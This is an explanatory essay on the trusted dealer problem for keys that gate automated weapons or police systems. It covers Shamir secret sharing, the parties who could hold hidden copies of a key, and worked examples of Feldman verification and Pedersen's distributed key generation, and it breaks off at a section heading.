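# The trusted dealer problem and distributed key generation for keys that gate the use of force

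## What a force-gating key is and why its maker matters

A force-gating key is a secret number that someone must use before an automated weapon or police system can apply force. A device or software in the system, called the lock, checks that the key has been used before it lets the system act. Several people each hold a piece of the key, called a share, so that no one can act alone. This is meant to stop one person or faction from taking control. Anyone who can get past the lock of an automated police force can use it without the cooperation of the many officers a human force would require.

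For automated systems this is only a design, but its parts have a long history in nuclear weapons. In the 1960s Gus Simmons, a mathematician at the US weapons laboratory Sandia, led the group that developed the first permissive action link, an electromechanical lock that stops unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. In *Gus Simmons*, a Sandia Lab News profile, he describes the aim as "separating the possession of a nuclear weapon from the ability to use it". Requiring several people to agree is older still. In *Nuclear Command and Control*, Ross Anderson (2020) recounts how the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 mistook American practice depth charges for an attack in October 1962 and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. The rules required all three senior officers on board to agree, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. From the late 1970s American planners feared that a Soviet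 strike on the national leadership would leave the arsenal intact but useless. According to Anderson, they responded with a backup system that let combinations of officeholders or field commanders jointly allow a weapon to be armed.

### Public keys, private keys and two kinds of gate

Early nuclear locks stored a code. Anderson notes that a worker who exposed the lock to replace its power supply might learn the code, so the designers could not use the same one in every weapon. Public-key cryptography avoids this problem by using two related numbers, a private key that its holder keeps secret and a public key that anyone may know. Under the *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), a federal standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the holder of the private key computes a signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can verify it. If someone alters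 the message afterwards, verification fails.

Whoever has the private key can immediately compute the public key. Computing the private key from the public key should take an attacker an impossible amount of computing, although Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) have reported mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. Those weaknesses do not affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards. Key pairs can also be used for encryption, where anyone can scramble a file with the public key but only the private key will unscramble it.

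A force-gating key is the private key of a public-private pair, and it can gate force in two ways. One is a signing gate, in which the lock stores the public key and accepts only orders that carry a valid signature. An order might name a place, a time limit and a serial number that prevents it from being used twice. An inspector can read everything in the lock without learning how to forge an order, but someone who can replace the stored public key with another can bypass the gate.

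With a decryption gate, the software that directs the force stays encrypted, so the machine cannot run it until the keyholders use the private key. Engineers would normally encrypt the software with a fast single-use key, then encrypt that small key with the public key.

The choice of gate determines how much a single use of the key releases. A signature approves one order, while decryption releases software that can carry out any number of orders until someone erases it, and anyone who copies the software before then no longer needs the key. A thief with a signing key still has to present a forged order to a lock, where a log may record it, but a thief with a decryption key can decrypt any copy of the encrypted file without going through a lock.

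### Splitting the key

A single holder of the private key could misuse it, lose it or die without passing it on. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. With padlocks, this takes 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Shamir's scheme instead gives each person one number, no longer than the secret itself.

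The method produces a k-of-n quorum, in which any k of the n keyholders can use the key and fewer cannot. The method needs a dealer, the person or device that creates the key, splits it and hands out the shares. The dealer picks a random polynomial of degree k − 1 whose value at zero is the key, and gives each keyholder the polynomial's value at a different nonzero point. Two points fix a line, three fix a parabola, and in general k points fix a polynomial of degree k − 1. From here on, t stands for k − 1, which is both the degree of the polynomial and the largest number of shares that reveal nothing about the key.

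All the arithmetic takes place modulo a prime number, which means that the numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Modulo 11, for instance, 12 becomes 1. Take a 2-of-3 split modulo 11. Here k is 2 and t is 1, so the polynomial is a straight line. The dealer has the key 6, draws the slope 2 at random, and gets

f(z) = 6 + 2z (mod 11).

The first keyholder receives f(1) = 8, the second receives f(2) = 10, and the third receives f(3) = 12, which wraps round to 1. Nobody receives f(0), because that is the key.

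Any two of them can recover it. Holders 1 and 2 see the line rise from 8 to 10 in one step, so its slope is 2, and one step back from 8 gives 6. Holders 2 and 3 have 10 and 1, which is also a rise of 2 because 12 wraps round to 1, and two steps back from 10 give 6. For holders 1 and 3, only a slope of 2 takes 8 to 1 in two steps, because 8 + 4 = 12, so they also get 6.

Holder 1 alone knows only that the line passes through 8 at z = 1. For every possible key there is exactly one such line:

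| Possible key | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope that fits the share 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

The dealer chose the slope at random from all eleven values, each with equal probability, so the eleven lines are equally likely and holder 1 learns nothing about the key from the share. The possible slopes must include zero, because otherwise holder 1 could have ruled out 8 as the key.

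Real schemes do the same with far larger primes, commonly more than 70 digits long. The size matters because Shamir's proof covers only the shares, and once a public key exists, anyone can test a guessed private key against it. Testing eleven guesses is almost instant, but testing a 70-digit number of them is infeasible.

### The trusted dealer problem

The dealer in the example knew that the key was 6 before there were any shares. After handing out 8, 10 and 1, the dealer could burn the worksheet or keep it in a drawer. The shares and the matching public key are the same in both cases, and any two shares still give 6, so the three holders cannot calculate from what they received whether the dealer still has the key. A dealer who destroys the record of the 6 but keeps a note of the shares 8 and 10 can also rebuild the key.

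Splitting the key again does not help either, because a dealer who kept the key still has it. Shamir points out that one can change all the shares without changing the key, by drawing a new polynomial with the same value at zero. With f(z) = 6 + 5z, the key is still 6 and the new shares are 0, 5 and 10. This defeats a thief who steals one share this year and another the next, because an old share and a new one do not lie on the same line.

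Published specifications address this problem with instructions. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, by Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, describes how a quorum can sign together and includes an appendix on key creation by a dealer. Participants trust this dealer to generate good randomness, keep the secret values confidential, and delete them after distributing the shares. Each participant must also check the share received and abort if the check fails. The check establishes that the share lies on the polynomial to which the dealer publicly committed, but it cannot detect whether the dealer kept the key.

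Exposure after the key's creation has better remedies. Shamir gave the example of a company whose cheque-signing machine briefly rebuilds the signing key when three executives insert their cards, then destroys it. Whoever controls the machine could copy the key in that moment. Threshold operation removes this risk because the keyholders sign or decrypt with their shares and never reassemble the key. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, write that such methods can decentralise trust in the creation, storage and use of keys. Splitting a key protects it in storage and threshold operation protects it in use, but if a dealer made the key, neither protects it during its creation.

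One property of threshold signing helps a dishonest dealer. In the scheme Connolly and colleagues specify, a signature made by a quorum verifies as if a single signer with the whole key had produced it. The lock's designers can therefore use ordinary verification software, but a signature the dealer makes alone passes the same check as one that required a quorum.

Ingemarsson and Simmons, who was still at Sandia, stated the problem early and bluntly in *A Protocol to Set Up Shared Secret Schemes* (1991). They called the existing schemes "autocratic" because each depended on one party, a person or a device, whom all the participants trusted unconditionally to choose the secret and hand out the shares. In a "democratic" scheme, every participant contributes to the secret, has equal influence on the result, and keeps their own contribution private. Both terms describe how a key is created, so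 a key can be autocratic even if a large majority must agree to use it.

The paper identifies one known exception to the need for a trusted party, a lock that requires every controller to agree. Two controllers each enter a private number when they set up the lock, which then opens only to the sum. The paper's examples of actions such a lock might control include opening a vault, enabling a weapon and firing a missile. If a smaller quorum is to suffice, the shares have to fit together mathematically, and until then it had seemed that only a trusted party could make them fit. The paper gives a protocol by which people who distrust one another can do it themselves. The only earlier treatment it identifies is by Catherine Meadows, whose main proposal replaced the dealer with an unconditionally trustworthy black box, which someone would still have to be trusted to build.

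How much this matters depends on whether the participants have anyone they all trust. Ingemarsson and Simmons thought that, more often than not, there is no such person in commercial and international applications. Finding one is probably no easier when the key controls armed force within a state, at least when the key is split because the institutions involved do not trust one another with it.

### Nine officeholders, five of whom must agree

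A state that wants shared control of its automated police and military systems might give one share of the key to each of nine officeholders from different institutions, so that any five of them can use it together. The nine might include the defence minister, a senior judge, the chair of a parliamentary committee and the head of a human rights commission. In the notation above, n is 9, k is 5 and t is 4, so the polynomial behind the shares has degree 4.

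These numbers fit a pattern that Shamir recommended for robustness, n = 2k − 1. Four shares can be lost to fire, death or sabotage, and the other five still work. An opponent who obtains four learns nothing about the key. Five officeholders must refuse to keep the system locked, because four refusals would still leave enough people to unlock it. Spreading the shares across institutions matters as much as the numbers, since a minister who could order five subordinates to sign would effectively hold the key.

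Cryptography can enforce the number of shares, but it cannot make the people who hold them careful. Anderson describes how a US Air Force plane flew from North Dakota to Louisiana in 2007 with six live hydrogen bombs that nobody knew were on board. Storage handlers, ground crew, a driver, a control centre and the navigator were all supposed to check, but none caught the error. In Anderson's reading, people under shared control rely on one another and slack off. A lock that opens when five officeholders sign would open even if four of them signed only because the first one did, without studying the order.

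That weakness at least leaves five people answerable for what happened, whereas a bad dealer can act without any of the nine. Suppose a technician at the defence ministry creates the key on a ministry computer, splits it nine ways and delivers the shares. Every officeholder has a genuine share, and a test with any five of them succeeds. But if the technician kept a copy of the key, he or she can sign an order alone and the lock will accept it. The judge, the committee chair and the other officeholders would find nothing wrong with their shares afterward. Even if the technician is loyal, anyone who could read that computer's memory or restore its backups might also obtain the whole key.

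## Listing everyone who could end up with the whole key

The ministry technician is only one of the people who might have the whole key without the nine officeholders knowing. An inspector's first task is to find the others by tracing the key through creation, storage, use and backup, and listing everyone who could copy it at each stage. Honest people go on the list too, because a trustworthy administrator can give in to a threat, or leave and hand the password to someone else.

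The list includes anyone who can read the key directly and anyone who can read k shares and rebuild it. The inspector has to count shares by who controls the machines that hold them, because nine shares in nine names may be stored on machines that two or three people control.

### Whoever makes the key, or the machine that makes it

A dealer necessarily has the whole key. When the dealer is a machine, the people who built it may be able to learn the key too. Organisations often create important keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that also stores and uses them. The HSM makes a key by drawing a random number, and its manufacturer could build it to draw numbers that the manufacturer can predict but that look random to everyone else.

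The computer scientist Steven Bellovin described an innocent route to the same result in *The RSA SecurID Problem* (2011). The company RSA sold SecurID tokens, small devices that display a new login code every 30 to 60 seconds. Each token contains a clock and a secret key K. It computes the code from K and the time with a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do but infeasible to reverse. The customer's login server looks up its own copy of K and checks that it gets the same code. The manufacturer therefore has to create K, load it into the token and give the customer a copy, while keeping track of which K belongs to which token. A tempting shortcut, Bellovin wrote, is to compute

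K = G(K′, serial number),

where G is another hash function and K′ is a master secret that the manufacturer keeps. Anyone with K′ could then recalculate the key of any token from its serial number.

Bellovin raised this as a question customers should ask their suppliers, not as an accusation against RSA. He also suggested asking whether the supplier stores backup copies of customers' keys. A state that buys HSMs for a force-gating key should ask both questions, because it will not find the answers by testing the devices. Numbers from a good hash function pass statistical tests of randomness. Buying nine devices instead of one does not help if they all come from a manufacturer who can predict the numbers each will draw.

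Bellovin was writing just after intruders had broken into RSA. In an open letter to customers in March 2011, RSA wrote that the intruders had extracted information about SecurID. It said the information did not enable a successful direct attack on customers but might help in a broader one. RSA did not say what the information was. Sophos, a security firm, later saw growing evidence that the tokens' keys were no longer secret, although RSA had not directly confirmed it. Customers could inspect their own login servers, but they had to rely on RSA to tell them what it had kept and what the intruders had taken.

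Someone can also intercept a copy of the key on its way from the maker to the user. The manufacturer of a SIM card stores a secret key on the chip and sends a copy to the mobile operator, whose network uses it to recognise the phone and encrypt its calls. The Intercept (2015) reported, based on documents from the whistleblower Edward Snowden, that the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ had harvested these keys in bulk in 2010 as card makers sent them to operators. According to the documents, many manufacturers sent the keys by email or ordinary file transfer with breakable encryption, and occasionally with none. In one two-week trial, GCHQ obtained 85,000 keys by searching six email addresses.

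The documents also describe a break-in at Gemalto, then the world's largest SIM card maker. In one slide, GCHQ said it believed it had the company's entire network. Six days after the report, Gemalto (2015) replied that a British and American operation had probably taken place. It said the operation had breached only office networks, where the company did not store SIM keys, and could not have led to a massive theft. Gemalto added that it had never sold cards to four of the twelve operators in the documents, including the Somali one that reportedly lost 300,000 keys. The company had a commercial interest in this answer and little time to investigate events more than three years old. Its objections mostly concern whose keys GCHQ took and where, so an inspector still has to list the factory, the operator and every mail server between them.

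Sakimura (2015), who works on digital identity, was surprised by the affair, having assumed that each chip created its own key pair and sent only the public key to the operator. A signing gate keeps the private key out of the lock, so the people who build, install and repair locks do not get a copy. SecurID tokens and SIM cards use the same secret at both ends, so the list must include everyone who handles either end.

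One agency makes the codes for American nuclear weapons. The NSA (2024), the US signals intelligence agency, says its work includes producing and distributing the keys and codes that the government uses to secure weapons. In NPR's *The revamped NSA museum opens with displays of former nuke secrets* (2022), the museum's director, Vince Houghton, shows the equipment that generated the nuclear codes from the 1980s until a few years earlier. One server generated both the codes that verify that a command comes from the president and the codes for particular weapons. In KUNC's *The National Security Agency revamps its museum revealing secrets* (2022), Houghton also shows the machine that made the "biscuit", the card with the president's personal codes. Crews in silos, submarines and bombers use other cards to check that an order is genuine. The official definition in NIST's *Nuclear Command and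 Control Information Assurance Material* covers what is needed both to release a weapon at the president's direction and to prevent its unauthorised use.

The United States thus relies on a trusted dealer for its most dangerous weapons, which is some evidence that a state can tolerate one. But the codes serve to convince human crews, so an NSA employee who copied them would still have to get a plausible order to a crew, whose members might question it. The lock on an automated weapon accepts any correctly signed order, so a dealer's copy of the key would be more useful there.

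### Shares that come together in one place

Suppose that the officeholders do without a dealer and create the key jointly, so that nobody ever has the whole of it. They will probably all run the same program, and its author could make it send every share to a server that the author controls. Cutting the computers off from the network blocks that route but leaves others. When k is 5, the shares are values of

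f(z) = s + a₁z + a₂z² + a₃z³ + a₄z⁴,

where s is the key and the program should draw the four other numbers at random. If the author can predict those four, any single share is enough to calculate s. In the earlier example, where the key was 6 and the slope 2, someone who knew the slope could take the first keyholder's share and subtract: 8 − 2 = 6. If the author can also predict the random numbers that went into s, even one share is unnecessary.

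The signatures themselves can leak the key. In the Schnorr signatures that Connolly and colleagues' scheme produces, each signature contains a number

z = r + c·s,

where r is a random number for one-time use and anyone can calculate c from the order, the public key and the rest of the signature. Whoever can predict r can work out s from a single signed order, as (z − r)/c. The author of the signing software therefore belongs on the list even if the software runs on computers that never touch a network. So does anyone who can send all the officeholders an update.

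The machines can also have a common owner. Multichain, a service that moved cryptocurrency between blockchains, relied on multi-party computation (MPC), in which several servers, or nodes, work jointly with shares of a key. According to the Fantom Foundation, a customer that later sued, a user agreement promised nodes "incapable of one-person control". On 21 May 2023 Chinese police took away Multichain's chief executive, known as Zhaojun. His colleagues learned from the node operators that their access had been revoked. In a statement reproduced in Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023), the team conceded that the node servers all ran under "Zhaojun's personal cloud server account" and that no one on the team could log in. The Block's *Multichain ceases operations as CEO's sister is detained in China* adds that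 the police had also taken his computers, phones and hardware wallets, which store cryptocurrency keys.

About $130 million left the project on 6 and 7 July. In Web3 is Going Just Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China*, the team said that an unknown party made that transfer, and that a few days later Zhaojun's sister moved about $107 million more into wallets she controlled to try to preserve it. Fantom won about $2.2 million in the High Court of Singapore's *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024), where it argued that its losses were possible because Zhaojun had full control. The judge noted that Multichain had "admitted as much" on Twitter but, as DL News reported, made no finding on the merits of the allegations against the company. The evidence for who controlled the servers is good because it comes from Multichain itself,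 but who took the $130 million remains unproven.

The owner of a cloud account can usually copy the disks of every server in it. However many nodes Multichain had, they offered little protection against the account's owner or anyone who obtained his password. When he was arrested, the operators were also locked out. An inspector of a key that gates the use of force should ask who pays for each keyholder's machine, who can reset its passwords and who can unlock the room it is in.

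The list also needs to include anyone who stores backup shares. Careful officeholders may leave copies of their shares with the state archive, and if five of them do, the archive can rebuild the key. The quorum already allows for some lost shares, and officeholders who still want backups can keep them in their own institutions.

With threshold operation, the keyholders can use the key without reassembling it. But reassembling it even once lets whoever runs the machine used to do so keep a permanent copy, so the inspector should also ask whether anyone has ever rebuilt the key for a test, a repair or a move to new equipment.

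The keyholders can do the same deliberately, since any five of the nine can pool their shares, and there are 126 such groups. Normal use requires five people to agree to each order, but after pooling, one of them can keep the whole key and sign later orders that the other four would refuse. A faction that arrests five officeholders and seizes their devices may get the same power without anyone's agreement. A later section discusses whether officeholders could ever prove that they have not pooled their shares.

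### The key that encrypts the file

With a decryption gate, someone can have everything they need without ever having held the force-gating key or a share of it. The weak point is the single-use key that encrypts the software file, which engineers usually call the data key. It is a symmetric key, which means that it both encrypts and decrypts. The procedure runs as follows:

1. A computer draws a random data key, commonly 256 bits long.
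2. It encrypts the file with the data key.
3. It encrypts the data key with the group's public key and stores the result beside the encrypted file.
4. It erases the data key and the unencrypted file.

To open the file, the quorum decrypts the small item from step 3 to get the data key, then uses that key to decrypt the file.

Whoever carries out the first three steps has had both the data key and the file. If that person skips the fourth step, or if the computer's backup system ran before it, a copy remains outside the nine officeholders' control. Someone with the data key does not need the group's private key, however carefully the officeholders created it together. The officeholders cannot detect the problem by opening the file, because it opens the same way whether or not someone kept the data key. The person who encrypts the file therefore poses the same problem as a trusted dealer.

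The list can be long. Programmers wrote the software and testers ran it before anyone encrypted it, and some of them may still have it on their own machines. Each new version has to be encrypted too, which gives someone another chance to keep a copy. When the quorum opens the file for legitimate use, threshold decryption keeps the group's private key in pieces but produces the whole data key on the computer that decrypts the file. The people who run that computer then join the list.

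A signing gate has no equivalent weakness. The clerk who drafts an order and submits it for signature sees the order and the finished signature, but if the signing software is sound, neither helps the clerk sign another order.

### What a hidden copy allows its holder to do

A hidden copy is the whole key, or enough shares to rebuild it, held by someone who is not supposed to have it. A copied signing key lets its holder forge orders. If the lock logs every order it accepts and the officeholders keep their own record of what they signed, comparing the two will reveal any order they did not sign. The officeholders' record is essential because a forged signature looks the same as a genuine one. But the comparison happens only after the lock has accepted the order, and one forged order may be enough to arrest the people who would have read the log. A forger who controls the log can also delete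 the entry.

The RSA theft was somewhat like the theft of a signing key, because the thieves had to present a code to a login server, where defenders might notice them. In June 2011 RSA confirmed, in a letter quoted in IT Pro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011), that someone had used the stolen information in an attempted attack on the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. Accounts of the damage differ. RSA's chairman, Coviello (2011), in *Written Testimony*, told a congressional committee that he knew of only one attack in which the stolen information had played a part, and that the target had reported it as unsuccessful. The head of US Cyber Command, Alexander (2012), in *Statement of General Keith B. Alexander*, told senators that intruders with counterfeit credentials had victimised at least one contractor and that some organisations outside the Defense Department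 had suffered breaches. Coviello was defending a product and Alexander was describing his command's successes, so neither was neutral. As a remedy, Cyber Command had every RSA token in the Defense Department replaced, and Alexander reported no intrusions there related to the theft.

A copied decryption key leaves less evidence, because its holder can open the file in private. The Intercept reported that intelligence agencies with stolen SIM keys could listen to calls without leaving a trace on the operator's network, and could decrypt calls they had recorded before getting the keys. Gemalto maintained that this was possible only on older, second-generation networks. Matthew Green, a cryptographer whom The Intercept interviewed, thought the keys mattered more on newer networks, because the encryption there is harder to break by other means.

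A decryption gate carries a risk similar to that of old recordings, because someone may copy the encrypted software today and obtain the key in five years. Replacing the key in the meantime protects only later versions of the software, and no one can recall a copy once it has been decrypted. With a signing gate, the officeholders can replace the key and have the locks reject the old one, provided they find out in time that someone has obtained it.

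An outsider can do little with control software without weapons to run it on. The greater risk is from people who already have the weapons, such as a defence ministry or the company that maintains its drones, because they would need only a copied data key to use them. On this comparison, a signing gate is safer where a hidden copy is the main concern, but only if those same people cannot modify the lock that enforces it.

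### The list for the nine officeholders

Suppose each of the nine officeholders keeps a share of the key that the ministry technician created on a separate computer, and all nine computers run a program from one contractor. The ministry's data centre houses six of the computers because those officeholders had no secure room of their own. The other three officeholders sent backup copies of their shares to the state archive. Before the handover, ministry staff rebuilt the key once to test it.

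| Point of exposure | Who it is here | What they could have |
|---|---|---|
| Dealer | The technician, and anyone who can read or restore the computer that created the key | The whole key |
| Maker of the generating device | The manufacturer of that computer, and the authors of its random number generator | The whole key, if they can predict its random numbers |
| Shared software | The contractor, and anyone who can send out an update | All nine shares |
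| Operator of several nodes | The data centre's administrators | Six shares |
| Reassembly | The staff who ran the test | The whole key |
| Backups | The state archive | Three shares |
| Pooling | Any five officeholders, or someone who can coerce five | Five shares |
| Encryption of the file (decryption gate only) | The software's developers, and whoever encrypted it | The data key and the software |

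Creating a new key jointly would take the technician off the list, and the test staff too if nobody rebuilt the new key for a test. The data centre's administrators would stay on it because they could read six of the new shares, as they could with the old ones. Moving two computers out of the building would leave the administrators with four shares, which reveal nothing about the key.

The archive's three shares are too few to rebuild the key, but an inspector who checks each row separately could miss a combination that has enough. If one company maintains the computers in both the archive and the data centre, its staff could read those three shares and the four that remain in the data centre. All seven belong to different officeholders, so the company would have two more shares than it needs.

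## Making the key jointly, step by step

To take the technician off the inspector's list, the officeholders have to create the key without a dealer. In the methods below, each of them contributes a secret random number, and the key is the sum of these numbers. The hard part is giving everyone a working share of the key without letting anyone calculate it. This section assumes that all participants follow the protocol, and the next deals with participants who cheat.

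### Adding secret numbers inside a lock

Ingemarsson and Simmons described the simplest method, a lock that sets its combination to the sum of its controllers' secret numbers. Suppose one controller enters 4719 and the other enters 8056. The lock adds them digit by digit, ignoring carries, and gets 2765. From then on, it opens to any two numbers that add up to 2765 in this way.

Neither controller knows the combination. Each possible combination corresponds to exactly one number the other controller could have entered, so each controller has a one in 10,000 chance of guessing it first time, the same as a stranger. With any number of controllers, even if all but one conspire and add up their numbers, every combination remains equally likely to them as long as the remaining controller is honest and has a good source of random numbers.

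Ingemarsson and Simmons found one other way to do this, in which each controller picks a random plane in space and the combination is the point where all the planes meet. This gives insiders an advantage, because each knows the point lies on their own plane.

### Letting any two of three open a vault

When the key is the sum of every controller's contribution, a single absent controller keeps the lock shut. Ingemarsson and Simmons avoid this by having each participant act as a dealer for their own contribution only. In their example, any two of three vice-presidents can open a bank vault.

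Each vice-president picks two random numbers, gives one to each colleague and uses the sum of the two as their own contribution. With arithmetic modulo 11, as in the earlier example, vice-president 1 might pick 10 and 4, which add up to 14 and wrap round to a contribution of 3. If the other two contribute 5 and 9, the combination is 3 + 5 + 9 = 17, which wraps round to 6.

| | From the contribution 3 | From the contribution 5 | From the contribution 9 |
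|---|---|---|---|
| Vice-president 1 knows | 3 (own) | 9 | 1 |
| Vice-president 2 knows | 10 | 5 (own) | 8 |
| Vice-president 3 knows | 4 | 7 | 9 (own) |

If vice-president 3 is away, the other two know their own contributions, 3 and 5, and can add their pieces of vice-president 3's contribution, 1 + 8 = 9, so they have all three. Vice-president 1 acting alone has only one piece of each colleague's contribution and can learn nothing about either contribution from it.

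Giving out these pieces lets the other two people rebuild a missing contribution. This adds no risk, because anyone who agrees to a 2-of-3 rule has already accepted that the other two may open the vault together. With nine officeholders, each would split their contribution among the other eight so that any five of those eight could rebuild it, and each would store nine numbers.

Participants can split their contributions in different ways. The head of the human rights commission, for example, could arrange her pieces so that no group can stand in for her unless it includes the judge. Jackson, Martin and O'Keefe (1997), in *Mutually Trusted Authority-Free Secret Sharing Schemes*, proved that the method can produce any rule about which groups may act, as long as adding people to an authorised group never removes its authority. They also distinguished a secret that emerges from the set-up, like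 this combination, from one fixed beforehand, like an existing code. They did not believe that participants could share the second kind without a trusted party, unless one of them was already entitled to open the lock alone. The officeholders therefore cannot use joint creation to make the technician's key safe. They have to make a new key and replace the public key in every lock.

The more serious of the vault method's two weaknesses is that the lock ends up with the whole combination. A bank can accept that for a single door that it guards, but an automated police force might have thousands of locks. If they all stored the same combination, anyone who took one machine apart could open the rest. The device that adds the numbers has the whole secret before anyone uses that secret, so it is effectively a trusted dealer.

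The other weakness is that a participant can prevent the others from opening the vault without him. Suppose vice-president 1 hands out 10 and 5 instead of 10 and 4. The vault opens normally whenever he is present. But when the other two try to open it without him, they calculate his contribution as 4 and the combination as 7, and the vault stays shut. He has given himself a veto, which the others discover only when he is away. Ingemarsson and Simmons acknowledged that their protocol prevents participants from gaining more power than the others accepted, but not from reducing the power of the others. They left that problem to a later paper.

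### A share that its holder can check

The spoiled vault is one case of a more general problem with secret sharing. Feldman (1987), in *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing*, pointed out that a faulty dealer can hand out shares that give different secrets to different groups, and that the holders may not notice. Verifiable secret sharing lets each holder check their share on receipt. The idea was about two years old by then, but in earlier schemes the participants had to exchange messages to prove a share was valid, and in the first of them the communication grew exponentially with t. In Feldman's scheme the dealer publishes a few numbers once, and each holder checks their share alone. He thought this would make it possible to share a secret among an entire nation.

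The check depends on a calculation that is easy to do and hard to undo. Everyone agrees on a large prime p, another prime q that divides p − 1, and a number g whose powers modulo p repeat after exactly q steps. For a small example, take p = 23, q = 11 and g = 2:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 2, modulo 23 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 9 | 18 | 13 | 3 | 6 | 12 |

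The next power, 2^11, is 2048, which is 1 modulo 23, so the sequence starts again. Exponents, like the shares, wrap round modulo 11, while the powers wrap round modulo 23.

A private key is an exponent, and the public key is g raised to that exponent. In the dealer's example the private key was 6, so the public key is 2^6 = 18. With numbers this small, anyone can find 18 in the bottom row and read off the 6. Recovering the exponent is called the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody knows a practical way to solve it on an ordinary computer for the primes that real systems use. Quantum computers may change that, which affects the choice of algorithm discussed later.

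Multiplying two powers of the same number adds their exponents. For instance, working modulo 23, 2^3 is 8 and 2^5 is 9. Their product is 72, which reduces to 3, and 2^8 also reduces to 3. People can therefore add numbers hidden as exponents without revealing them.

In Feldman's scheme, the dealer publishes g raised to each coefficient of the secret polynomial. These powers are called commitments because the dealer cannot later claim to have used a different polynomial. With g = 2 and arithmetic modulo 23, the commitments for the line 6 + 2z are 2^6 = 18 and 2^2 = 4. Holder 1, whose share is 8, calculates 2^8 = 3 from the share and 18 × 4 = 3 from the commitments. The results match, so the share is on the line.

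In general, if the commitments are A₀, A₁, …, A_t, holder j checks that

g^f(j) = A₀ × A₁^j × A₂^(j²) × … × A_t^(j^t) (mod p).

The right-hand side is the polynomial's value at j, calculated entirely in the exponent. Connolly and colleagues have participants make this check on shares from a trusted dealer. The check would have caught the spoiled vault, but it doesn't prevent the dealer from knowing the key.

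### Pedersen's protocol

Torben Pedersen removed the dealer in *A Threshold Cryptosystem without a Trusted Party* (1991). He extended an approach he credits to Ingemarsson and Simmons, in which each participant deals out their own contribution, by adding Feldman's check. His protocol produces a public key without anyone adding up the private contributions. Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* explains that it amounts to running Feldman's scheme n times in parallel, once with each participant as dealer. Cryptographers also call it Joint-Feldman.

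Call the value that one holder's polynomial takes at another holder's number a subshare. The protocol then runs as follows:

1. Holder i draws a random contribution xᵢ and calculates g^xᵢ. At first the holder publishes only a seal on this value, such as a hash of it mixed with random padding. When all the seals are public, everyone reveals the values behind them.
2. Holder i draws a random polynomial fᵢ of degree t whose value at zero is xᵢ, and publishes g raised to each of the other t coefficients.
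3. Holder i signs the subshare fᵢ(j) and sends it privately to holder j, doing the same for every other holder, and keeps fᵢ(i).
4. Holder j checks every incoming subshare against the sender's commitments.
5. If a check fails, holder j complains by publishing the faulty subshare with the sender's signature on it, and stops.
6. If every check succeeds, holder j adds up the n subshares. The total is holder j's share of the key.
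7. Everyone multiplies the n values g^xᵢ together to get the public key. Each holder signs it, and a certification authority checks the signatures and issues a certificate for it.

The seals in the first step make everyone fix a contribution before seeing anyone else's. The signatures in the third step let anyone who complains prove who sent the faulty number. The certification authority sees only public values, so it does not belong on the list of those who could have the key.

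The protocol works because polynomials can be added. If F is the sum of all the holders' polynomials, then the subshares that holder j receives add up to F(j), which is an ordinary Shamir share of F(0). The private key is F(0), the sum of all the contributions. The holders never write down F, and no one needs to calculate F(0). Since holder j's subshares are all values at the same point, holder j can keep their total and discard the subshares themselves. The bank's method would leave each of nine officeholders with nine numbers.

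### A complete run with three holders

Here is a complete run for a 2-of-3 quorum, with p = 23, q = 11 and g = 2. The holders' contributions are 3, 5 and 9, as in the bank example. Since t is 1, the polynomials are straight lines, so each holder draws a random slope to go with their contribution.

| | Secret line | Published commitments | Value for holder 1 | Value for holder 2 | Value for holder 3 |
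|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder 1 | 3 + 4z | 8 and 16 | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Holder 2 | 5 + 2z | 9 and 4 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Holder 3 | 9 + 7z | 6 and 13 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| Combined | 6 + 2z | 18 and 4 | 8 | 10 | 1 |

Holder 1's commitments are 2^3 = 8 and 2^4 = 16. At z = 3, holder 1's line equals 3 + 12 = 15, which wraps round to 4, so holder 1 sends 4 to holder 3.

Holder 3 checks the subshare by calculating 2^4 = 16 from the number received and comparing it with the value from the commitments, 8 × 16^3. Since 16^3 is 2 modulo 23, that value is also 16, so the subshare is good. If the 4 had arrived as a 5, the first calculation would have given 2^5 = 9 modulo 23, and holder 3 would have complained. The three holders make six of these checks in total, one for each subshare sent from one holder to another.

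Each holder then adds up their column, modulo 11. Holder 1 gets 7 + 7 + 5 = 19, which is 8 modulo 11. Holder 2 gets 0 + 9 + 1 = 10. Holder 3 gets 4 + 0 + 8 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11. The public key is 8 × 9 × 6 = 432, which is 18 modulo 23.

These are the same shares the dealer handed out in the first example, and the key is again 6. The combined row shows the line 6 + 2z for the reader's benefit, but nobody in the run calculates it. Holder 1 knows its own contribution, 3, and has seen one point on each of the other two lines. A single point is compatible with every possible contribution. The only other clues are the published powers, and with full-sized numbers holder 1 could not recover the exponents from them.

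The result is identical either way, so an inspector who sees only 8, 10, 1 and 18 cannot tell whether three people ran the protocol or one person dealt the numbers from a worksheet. The inspector has to watch the run to get evidence of which happened.

Anyone can also use the combined commitments, 18 and 4, to calculate a public value for each holder's share. For holder 1 it is 18 × 4 = 3 modulo 23, which is 2^8. For holders 2 and 3 it is 12 and 2. These values let anyone check later that each holder is using the right share, without revealing the shares.

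### The same run with nine officeholders

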